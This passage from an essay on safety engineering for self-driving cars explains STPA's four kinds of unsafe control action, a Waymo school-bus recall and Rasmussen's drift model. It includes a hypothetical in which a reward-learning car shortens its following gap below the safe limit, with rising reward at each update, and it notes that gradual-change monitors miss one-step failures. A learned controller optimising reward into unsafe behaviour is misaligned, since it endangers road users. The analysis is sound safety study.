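The reply is weaker if the aim is to assign blame. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest holding manufacturers to a higher standard if their agents cause harm intentionally than if the harm results from negligence or accident. A manufacturer whose car failed to detect a pedestrian could then face the higher standard because of a high quotient. A court would learn more from the manufacturer's records, which might show whether its engineers knew the penalty was too low.

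### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, developed STAMP and STPA, a hazard analysis method based on it. The method avoids the question of intention. Analysts list the commands each controller can give and consider four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows these four ways for the command "stay stopped" when a car meets a school bus.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
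|---|---|
| Not giving the command when it is needed | The car drives past the bus without stopping |
| Giving it when it causes a hazard | The car stops in fast traffic for a parked bus with no lights flashing, and a lorry hits it from behind |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes too late and stops among the children crossing |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The car drives on with the stop arm still out, or stays after the bus has left and blocks an ambulance |

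The fault in Waymo's school-bus recall belongs in the last row because the cars stopped and then moved off too soon. The incident of 12 January 2026 is of the same type but had a different cause. In that case, the car moved after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. STPA can also treat the remote agent as a controller and the wrong answer as a separate unsafe control action.

This approach suits a controller that keeps learning because the list of unsafe actions depends on the machine and its hazards, not on the current policy. Driving past a stop arm is unsafe whatever the cause, so engineers can run the same tests after every update. But the list doesn't show how to fix the problem. In a further step of STPA, analysts look for the causes of each unsafe action, and they again have to ask whether the car recognised the bus and whether something outweighed the rule.

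The list also covers only hazards that the analysts thought of. For the slip-road controller, someone would have had to realise in advance that staying stopped could be a problem.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

In 1997, Rasmussen proposed a model of how whole organisations become unsafe. It places everyday work inside three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People often can't see that boundary and may cross it many times without consequences before an accident. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they have to keep countering both pressures.

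Learning from reward can produce a similar drift. Suppose a car keeps a two-second gap to the vehicle in front, and anything below 1.2 seconds is unsafe. A shorter gap saves a little time, so each update cuts the gap by 1%. The 51st update takes it below 1.2 seconds. If no vehicle ahead has braked hard by then, every update has increased the reward, and the learner has no data showing that anything is wrong.

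An engineer who logged the gap would have early warning of the problem. Bragg and Habli call such signs leading indicators and want learning systems to monitor them during operation. Choosing what to monitor is harder when engineers don't understand how the policy makes its decisions.

In Rasmussen's model, many people make separate adjustments under competing pressures, whereas a learner usually follows a single reward that its designers can change. A suitable penalty for short gaps would discourage them at every update, without the repeated effort that a safety campaign needs. A frozen policy doesn't drift while it is in use, but the company that retrains it may drift by accepting slightly smaller margins with each release.

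A controller can also drift without commercial pressure or any need to save time or effort. In Rohrs and colleagues' example, a steady disturbance was enough to make the gain drift.

Learned controllers can also leave their safe operating envelope in one step, as Waymo's cars did with a single software release. A monitor that looks for gradual change gives no warning of this.
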